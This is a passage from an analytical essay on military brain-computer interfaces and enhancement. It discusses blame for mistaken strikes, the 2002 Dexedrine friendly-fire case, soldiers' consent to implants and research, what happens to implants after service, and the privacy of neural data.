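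Anna Gielas, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge, examined the legal side in 2025 for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. After an allegedly accidental killing, investigators would have to work out whether the soldier intended it, the device malfunctioned or the software misread his brain. The software might even respond to brain activity he was unaware of. In the rooftop example, the soldier at least pressed a button, but if the brain's response had fired the missile directly, nobody would have consciously decided to kill that man. One option Gielas raises is to prohibit BCIs from directly controlling weapons, so that a soldier would still have to press a button.

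She also suggests that recordings of a soldier's stress and mental workload could help investigators tell an honest error from misconduct. They would be weak evidence, because a recording might show that the soldier was alert and calm when he approved the strike, but not that he believed the tube was a weapon. An army could also use the recording against him by arguing that an alert, calm soldier had no excuse.

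The approval button makes the weapon semi-autonomous, so the system would not need the senior review. If the army treated the headset and the ranking software as separate from the missile, the directive might not apply to them at all, because it covers only weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes to close this kind of gap by treating the software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

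Trump's June memorandum would do little for the man on the roof. Its accountability clause makes commanders answerable for censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and breaches of civil liberties, but does not mention mistaken strikes. Another clause requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's approval, so a designer who discovered the fault after delivery could report it but not switch the system off.

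The soldier acted last, but he had only four seconds and did not know how unreliable the alarms were. The commander chose the four seconds, and the designer knew about the alarms. Blame should depend on what each of them knew and could change, so much of it belongs to the commander and the designer. The soldier would bear more of it if he had had ten minutes and clear information.

Moreno never states a rule of this kind in the Vice interview or in the joint papers of 2012 and 2022. Those works raise the problem of control but do not address how to divide the blame. Elke Schwarz writes in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026) that the responsibility gap remains open despite "reams of scholarship". She objects that the debate has narrowed to legal compliance, even though a lawful killing can still be wrong.

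### The friendly-fire bombing in Afghanistan

Tennison and Moreno mention a real case in which an enhancement complicated the question of blame. Two American pilots bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan, killing four and injuring eight, after taking Dexedrine, an amphetamine that the Air Force supplied to fight fatigue. The bombing took place near Kandahar in April 2002, though Tennison and Moreno's article seems to date it to 2003. The pilots' use of the drug became widely known in January 2003, when their lawyers raised it at a military hearing.

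The Canadians were holding a night firing exercise. Major Harry Schmidt saw the gunfire from the air and thought it was aimed at him and his flight leader, Major William Umbach. A controller told him to hold fire. Moments later he said he was acting in self-defence, then dropped a laser-guided bomb. The Air Force dropped the manslaughter charges against both men. It reprimanded Umbach and let him retire. In 2004 a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and docked him more than $5,000 in pay.

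Nobody proved that the Dexedrine had affected Schmidt's judgement, but he knew he had taken it, and investigators had a recorded instruction to compare with what he did. The soldier on the headset might not know that the device had acted on him, and there might be no recorded instruction. A pill may also make a pilot jumpy in general, but it doesn't direct him to a particular man on a roof. In both cases, the person who fires faces the charge, although the institution supplied the enhancement.

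### What the expert panel expected

Moreno was one of 33 participants in the 2022 horizon scan, which also took up these questions. Each participant scored all 62 problems from 0 to 1,000 for plausibility, novelty and impact. The organisers then subtracted each person's average and divided by the spread of that person's scores, so that generous and harsh markers counted equally. At least two people, called "cynics", investigated each surviving problem in more depth. Twenty participants then met in Boston to choose the final 12.

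This was a careful way to collect opinions, but 26 of the 33 participants came from the humanities and social sciences. They were better placed to spot ethical problems than to say when a technology would work. The organisers warn that agreement in such a mixed group may not mean accuracy.

The panel expected AI-aided military decisions to matter within five years, by mid-2027. That was a safe forecast, since Trump has already ordered the security agencies to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models. The panel gave the example of a ship that might be sunk by a hypersonic missile while waiting for a human decision. It also asked what an officer should do when given a "59% chance of attack", and whether that is enough to justify killing someone. Better training would help the officer understand the number, but someone would still have to decide how certain he must be before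 he kills.

Many participants arrived in Boston assuming that a human would always stay in the loop. Some changed their minds during the discussion, at least for uses such as logistics, where a machine might make better decisions. They also noticed that if the human is removed, there is no one to enhance.

The panel placed the hacking of BCIs more than ten years away, after mid-2032. Most BCIs would need data from outside, which gives an attacker a way in, and one attack could harm hundreds or thousands of soldiers at once. The panel placed links between brains in the same period, although researchers had connected up to five people without surgery by 2019. It asked who is responsible if one soldier notices a target, another judges it hostile and a third fires. It suggested that collective responsibility might suit such a group better than individual blame, but did not develop a model. Under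 collective responsibility, both commanders and soldiers could avoid personal blame.

### Whether scientists should take part

Scientists make some of the decisive choices long before a soldier puts on the headset. In 2004, Moreno proposed funded ethics research and outside advisers with security clearances, which would allow scrutiny at that stage. The advisers could ask for a device's false-alarm rate before it reached a unit.

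He and Tennison also argued in 2012 that scientists should not cut their ties with the military, because the same research might then continue in secret with less accountability. Cutting ties completely would be difficult anyway, since research can have both civilian and military uses, and scientists may not foresee the military ones. Moreno told Vice that his favourite example is Albert Einstein, whose colleagues had to convince him in the late 1930s that his theory could be relevant to a bomb.

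The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson thinks most rational people would prefer a world without military neuroscience, but that some in the Pentagon find such research "too delicious to ignore". Tennison and Moreno quote him and reply that dual use makes such a world unlikely. This is a prediction about what other people will do, and it doesn't show that a particular scientist ought to join in.

Around 2010 the neuroscientist Curtis Bell circulated a pledge among his colleagues. Signers promised not to knowingly take part in applying neuroscience to violations of human rights or international law, such as torture and aggressive war. The pledge does not rule out all military work, so a scientist could sign it and still sit on one of Moreno's advisory panels. The word "knowingly" is its weak point, for the reason Einstein's case illustrates.

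Tennison and Moreno find their own precedent in the nuclear scientists who opposed atomic weapons and contributed to the test-ban treaties of the 1960s. But those scientists had influence partly because they objected in public, so the example supports open dissent at least as much as quiet advice. Working with the military can also mean taking its money. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the 2022 paper by Moreno and his colleagues, who disclosed the grant. They also criticise military researchers for giving volunteers only perfunctory accounts of a study's military benefits.

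A dispute in 2026 raised some doubt about the case for engagement. The AI company Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon when it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A neuroscientist with a single grant would have far less bargaining power than Anthropic.

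## Consent to enhancement, and life after service

A commander may order a soldier to use a BCI as approved equipment, or a researcher may ask the soldier to volunteer for an experiment with one. US rules give the soldier much more freedom to refuse the experiment than to refuse the order.

### Refusing an approved enhancement

In a passage from *Mind Wars* that Tennison and Moreno quote, Moreno writes that the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, requires soldiers to accept "medical interventions that make them fit for duty". He calls experimental treatments "a harder case", because the government tends to defer to commanders in combat even when a treatment is unproven. (As printed, the government defers when commanders expect "more harm than good", which is probably a slip for the opposite.)

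The Code makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order but does not list compulsory treatments, so a soldier's duty to accept a treatment depends on whether a commander may lawfully order it. Before a military operation, federal law requires a soldier's consent to any drug that is investigational or not approved for the intended use. Only the president can waive this requirement, in writing, on grounds of national security. A similar rule protects the right to refuse products, including devices, that the Food and Drug Administration has authorised only for emergencies.

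Whether soldiers could refuse Covid-19 vaccines depended on regulatory approval. They could decline them under the emergency authorisation, but in August 2021, the day after the regulator fully approved Pfizer's vaccine, the Pentagon made vaccination compulsory. The services discharged thousands who refused before Congress ended the mandate.

An approved BCI could follow the same path, though it is less clear that an enhancement makes anyone "fit for duty". A rested pilot who can already fly doesn't need a headset to be fit. But an army could raise the standard by buying a cockpit designed for pilots with headsets, because a pilot without a headset would then be unfit to fly it.

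Latheef and Henschke (2020), in *Can a Soldier Say No to an Enhancing Intervention?*, conclude that in some circumstances a soldier cannot refuse an enhancement, partly because he accepted military life when he signed up. They count better memory and attention as increasing personal autonomy because both help a person act on his own reasons under stress. They also ask whether a soldier can autonomously refuse an enhancement that would make him more autonomous, and whether he can justify refusing one that would improve his moral decisions.

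The puzzle is weaker than it looks, because a man can turn down an education that would widen his choices and the refusal is still his own. On moral decisions, Latheef and Henschke themselves cite research in which electrical stimulation improved threat detection and other research in which it increased risk-taking. A soldier who spots threats faster and takes more risks may well make worse decisions about whom to shoot. Latheef and Henschke do not claim that soldiers generally lose the right to refuse, and they want safeguards for consent.

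### Volunteering for an experiment

Under the Pentagon rules that Moreno and colleagues describe, superior officers may not take part when researchers recruit subjects. Researchers must obtain informed consent, provide medical supervision and let a subject end the experiment. An independent ombudsman or monitor oversees recruitment and the study. Britain appoints an independent medical officer to look after the volunteers, and in both countries an ethics committee must approve the research.

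These rules exist because a signed consent form is weak evidence of free choice when a superior asks for the signature. They deal best with direct pressure, but a captain who stays out of the room may still learn who volunteered and may later write their evaluations. Latheef and Henschke point out that a commander, a technical specialist and a doctor would all normally know about an enhancement, and that the rest of the unit might have to know if the army tested it during an operation.

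The protection also depends on how the military classifies the activity. When Navy SEALs tried a brain-stimulating headset at five sites, they could have been classed as research subjects or as personnel testing new equipment. If a commander can call a trial an equipment evaluation, he may avoid the rules on recruiting research subjects.

### Whether military need can justify the risk

Moreno and his five co-authors start from the usual standard for medical trials, that a treatment must be likely to help patients and that no less costly treatment would do as well. A healthy soldier has no condition to treat, and while an enhancement might improve his chances of surviving a battle, a device that helps him select targets may do nothing for him personally. They conclude that a military benefit must offset his medical risk, so researchers must show military necessity, meaning that the device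 would do something for the mission that no less costly means could.

Some current practice is poor by this standard. In 2019 a US Army laboratory testing anti-fatigue drugs told volunteers only that they would contribute to knowledge of "possible uses for these medications in a military operational setting". British guidance asks researchers to describe any benefit to the participant and "if none, state none", an instruction that makes sense only if the benefits are medical.

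The RAND Corporation's study of BCIs for ground troops also falls short, because it assessed whether BCIs would be useful rather than whether they are necessary. Moreno and colleagues add that it considered only two tasks, clearing a building of insurgents and evacuating the wounded. Armies that fight insurgents also need people who speak the local language and can settle disputes without force, while a war with Russia or China would make quite different demands. RAND did warn that BCIs could create new points of failure and give an enemy ways to influence soldiers, which helps in weighing the risks but doesn't establish whether the technology is necessary.

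The test is hard to apply because nobody can show that a device is the least costly way to identify targets without knowing how well it works, and finding that out may require the trial. Moreno and colleagues accept that the judgement is speculative at this stage and want military analysts to help prepare studies. But those analysts may work for the institution that wants the device, so an ethics committee would also need someone to argue for using the radio or the touchscreen instead.

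Even with proof of necessity, the committee would still have to decide how much risk to allow. Suppose an implant saves half a second in identifying a target, but one recipient in five has a surgical complication. Surgeons can estimate the harm and officers can guess what half a second is worth, but they have no common unit for comparing the two. Moreno and colleagues liken the problem to balancing apples and oranges, and offer no method for solving it. A limit on the risk to each subject, set before anyone discusses the mission, would at least prevent people from using a sufficiently important mission to justify any injury, however severe.

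They also try to show that enhancement has an indirect medical benefit by comparing it with vaccination. One person's vaccination makes little difference to others, but when enough people are vaccinated, herd immunity protects most of the group. They argue that successful enhancements similarly protect most of an army's soldiers by protecting the army against defeat.

The comparison with herd immunity has several flaws. Unlike a virus, an enemy can buy implants too, and then both armies carry the medical risk for no advantage. A more capable unit may also get more dangerous missions. And twenty people in a trial protect nobody yet, so they resemble volunteers for an untested vaccine more than members of an immune population. Moreno and colleagues take the vaccine point from the philosopher Jason Brennan, who was defending mandatory vaccination. If enhancement worked like herd immunity, that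 would also give an army a reason to compel soldiers to be enhanced, which is awkward in a paper about voluntary consent.

Two of the six authors, Hereth and Evans, were more sceptical two months later. In *Can We Justify Military Enhancements?* (2022), they argue that neither a compelling military need nor the pursuit of strategic dominance justifies rapid work on enhancement. They settle for a "least-worst" justification, which is that untested enhancements are already spreading among civilians and soldiers, so there is good reason to find out whether they work. This is a sensible case for testing the pills and headsets that soldiers already use, but a much weaker one for a new implant that nobody would have unless the army developed it.

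*How Do We Justify Research into Enhanced Warfighters?* suggests that, besides military effectiveness, the research could be justified by reducing the risk to soldiers and by protecting third parties such as civilians. A committee could then compare injuries to research subjects with injuries avoided elsewhere, which is easier than comparing them with a military advantage of half a second.

### Pressure, and the case for allowing surgery

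Moreno and colleagues deny that soldiers are as vulnerable as children, prisoners or the very poor. Soldiers can understand a risk and decide to take it for their country, so the authors see no reason to rule out brain surgery in advance. They say researchers must settle whether implants are necessary before considering the surgical risk. They call unnecessary human research "egregiously unethical" and find the case for combat implants unsubstantiated, so by their own standard nobody should start a human trial yet.

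The paper was funded by an Air Force grant, which is a reason for caution about the authors' claim that researchers sometimes overcompensate for soldiers' vulnerability. But they declared no financial conflict of interest, and the proof of necessity they demand would make the Air Force's own research harder to approve.

Ten years earlier, Tennison and Moreno had warned that civilians might feel subtle pressure to enhance themselves to keep up at school or work, and that the danger of coercion was "much more pronounced" in the armed forces. They thought the ethical implications would be "immense" if a soldier could not refuse something as invasive as remote control of his brain.

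The two papers are compatible if we distinguish competence from freedom. A sergeant may understand every line of a consent form and still sign because he wants a promotion. The 2012 warning, a short passage in a broad survey of the field, concerns enhancements that a soldier may not be free to decline. The 2022 paper is about research with special protections, and it also acknowledges the pressures of rank and peers. But its argument that soldiers are competent does not show that they are free, so it relies on the safeguards to address that worry. Neither paper offers evidence of how well the safeguards work.

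Latheef and Henschke regard soldiers as a vulnerable group. They compare them with prisoners because both live under authority and have little privacy, though they recognise that the two groups differ. Hereth and Evans likewise deny that a soldier's willingness is enough, given the history of coercion and exploitation in military research. The expert panel behind the 2025 horizon scan, which included Moreno, was concerned about pressure that falls short of coercion. Hereth and colleagues describe soldiers who fear losing a promotion or a desirable posting, or looking disloyal to their comrades. A ban on recruitment by superior officers does not remove any of these fears.

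Gielas proposes that US Special Operations Command support medical BCI trials for injured troops who volunteer now, instead of waiting for enhancement technology. In one comparison, 58% of special-forces amputees stayed in the service, so evidently many injured troops want to return to duty. Such a trial could offer its subjects a medical benefit, which would remove the main difficulty in the 2022 paper.

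Another difficulty is that a man who has lost the use of his arm may see the trial as his last hope and disregard the risks. Moreno and colleagues note that very ill patients often overestimate what an experimental treatment will do for them, and expect healthy soldiers to be less prone to this. Special-operations troops also tend to play down their injuries. Gielas therefore wants researchers to explain the device over several sessions and ask volunteers to imagine living with it. Someone who attends three four-hour sessions a week for 40 weeks would commit about 480 hours a year.

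### Agreeing to a device that changes

An AI-enabled BCI adapts to its user, so its risks may grow after the user has consented. Moreno and colleagues compare this with the first trials of a drug, which are meant to find out how toxic it is. Researchers can't describe risks they have yet to find, but they can say honestly what they don't know and how they plan to deal with harm.

James Giordano, the National Defense University neuroethicist, told Sternstein that the use of neural data requires "ongoing, active informed consent", with the chance to opt out without penalty. Opting out is easy with headphones but may require a second operation with an implant. If a system learns continuously, there is also no obvious time to ask for consent again, so researchers would have to decide in advance which changes require it. A clear example would be a new function, such as stimulation in a device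 that previously only recorded.

The device might affect whether a soldier agrees to continue. Annett, Shook and Giordano (2025), in *Re-constructing and Construing the Warfighter*, describe the enhanced soldier as "more compliant, less interruptible". If stimulation makes a man calmer and more willing to go along with others, his agreement to continue is weaker evidence of what he wants than his original consent was. Researchers could switch off the stimulation before asking him, provided its effects wear off. Hereth and colleagues also warn that an army could alter a connected BCI on grounds of military necessity without asking the soldier.

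### What the officers said

The officer survey by Sattler and colleagues tested some of these ideas. It began with three workshops of 8, 24 and 10 people. After the first, the researchers wrote scenarios for the other two, including one about a pilot offered a stimulant and one about a soldier with an implant that others could monitor and adjust remotely. Participants saw remote manipulation of a soldier's mind or senses as a serious breach of dignity.

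The team invited 1,353 people from five later cohorts to take the survey. Of these, 381 started it, and the team analysed 332 complete responses, about a quarter of the number invited.

| Statement | Agreed or agreed very much |
|---|---|
| The military should supply enhancement pills to support missions | 30.7% |
| Soldiers should be allowed to refuse an order to take the pills | 74.1% |
| Soldiers should decide freely whether to join research on the pills | 91.0% |
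| Soldiers should decide freely whether to join research on neural implants | 88.8% |
| Soldiers should know before surgery whether they can keep an implant | 96.1% |
| An enhancing implant supplied for service is military property | 23.9% |

The officers' support for letting soldiers refuse pills is striking because these officers might be the ones giving the order to take them. But support was lower among officers who favoured supplying the pills and among those with more deployments.

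The survey had no question on whether a soldier may refuse an order to have an approved implant. Its question about refusing an order covered only pills, and its question about free choice over implants covered only research. The 88.8% therefore does not support a general right to refuse implants.

No enlisted soldiers took part, although they would probably receive many of the orders. About 88% of respondents served in European forces, only 15 belonged to a medical branch, and officers interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Sattler and colleagues call the work a pilot study, and the results give a useful first look at what future commanders think.

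### Giving the device back

In his interview with Vice, Moreno asked what happens when someone leaves the service and has to give up a device that "expands their consciousness". He said that many veterans who hand in their rifle after three or four tours go straight out and buy a gun. An implant would be harder to replace, because a veteran can't buy a military one, and even if he could, he would need a surgeon to fit it and a company to maintain it.

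People can quickly become attached to such devices. Sattler and colleagues cite research at Case Western Reserve University in which test subjects had to return advanced prosthetic hands that gave them a sense of touch. Some said returning them was worse than losing their own hand. Gielas describes a woman with severe epilepsy whose experimental implant warned her of seizures. Surgeons removed it after the company ran into financial trouble, and she said the device had been part of her.

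The workshop officers thought it would be unfair to replace an advanced prosthetic limb with an ordinary one. Among the survey respondents, 23.9% agreed that an enhancing implant belongs to the military, 26.5% disagreed, and 46.7% thought removal should depend on whether the implant treats a condition or enhances a function. That distinction fails for a wounded soldier whose new arm is stronger than the one he lost, because the device both treats and enhances.

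Annett, Shook and Giordano (2025), in *Super Soldiers or Social Burden?*, argue that reversing an enhancement is as experimental as installing it. Removing a BCI completely could do more damage than implanting it, and leaving part of it in place creates new problems as the veteran starts another career. They call for continued care and guidelines for supporting veterans. In the horizon scan, Hereth and colleagues imagine a soldier whose implant lets him sense electric fields. If the army switches off the implant for security reasons when he leaves, the loss may be a kind of disability, even though he knew from the start that this would happen.

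Letting a veteran keep an enhancement device may not solve the problem. Adam Henschke argues, according to the University of Twente's *UT philosophy professor Adam Henschke publishes new article on military enhancement*, that an enhancement for war can be a disenhancement in civilian life. A device that keeps a man alert to every movement is valuable on patrol but could make him miserable in a supermarket. He should be able to keep it or have it removed, and either choice will cost money for years.

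The 96.1% result is therefore only a starting point. Before surgery, a soldier needs to know whether he can keep the implant, who will repair it and update its software, and who will pay for an operation if it fails. *The Ethical and Legal Significance of Super Soldiers* (2024) describes an Air Force-funded conference in April 2023 at which CERL, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, discussed long-term care and the removal of enhancements. Civilian users have since gone further towards a code of practice. The BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026) makes recommendations in 13 areas, including consent, compensation, data privacy and care after a trial, based on the experience of people who have taken part in implant research.

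Refusing an enhancement could also affect soldiers after they leave service. Hereth and colleagues consider treatments that might protect soldiers from post-traumatic stress by dulling their response to killing. If these were optional, veterans' services might decide that a soldier who declined had forfeited later care. Soldiers would then have a strong reason to accept the treatment, even though they were formally free to refuse it.

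### Who sees the brain data

Moreno and colleagues want researchers to tell volunteers what a BCI records, what else the data could reveal, who may see it and how the researchers will protect it. Military patients already have limited rights over their medical information. Other agencies, drug companies and allied governments may ask for brain data, and enemies may try to steal it.

Neurable, which is developing brain-monitoring headsets for the Air Force, told Sternstein that it discards signals it doesn't need and encrypts the rest in transit. The Air Force laboratory removes names from the data during experiments. These measures help protect the data from thieves, but encryption does not protect a soldier from someone with authorised access. According to the project's official award record, the commander would get feedback as well as the soldier. Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist at the Neurorights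 Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, fears that superiors could discriminate against people whose brains do not respond to the training.

A commander has good reason to ground an exhausted pilot, but he needs to know only that the pilot is unfit to fly today and does not need the recording. The officers in the workshops wanted more openness. They did not see confidentiality as a virtue and thought everyone on a mission should know who was enhanced and how, so that they could predict what their comrades would do. Their argument supports telling a team that a man has an implant, but it does not require showing them his stress levels or signs of illness.

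US privacy law offers soldiers little protection. The main federal law on medical privacy dates from 1996 and does not cover most app developers or makers of consumer wearables. Only California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana protected neural data in their consumer privacy laws, according to the January 2026 Marine Corps Times version of Sternstein's article. Those laws are poorly suited to soldiers, because their employer is the Pentagon.

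Removing a soldier's name from his EEG recordings may not protect his privacy for long. EEG can reveal epilepsy and mild cognitive impairment, and in the laboratory, algorithms can already use it to narrow down a person's identity. Jared Genser, a lawyer who co-founded the Neurorights Foundation, expects better AI to extract more from old recordings and trace them back to individuals. A soldier who agrees to share his data at 20 cannot know what it will reveal when he is 40, so a consent form should state when the military will delete it.
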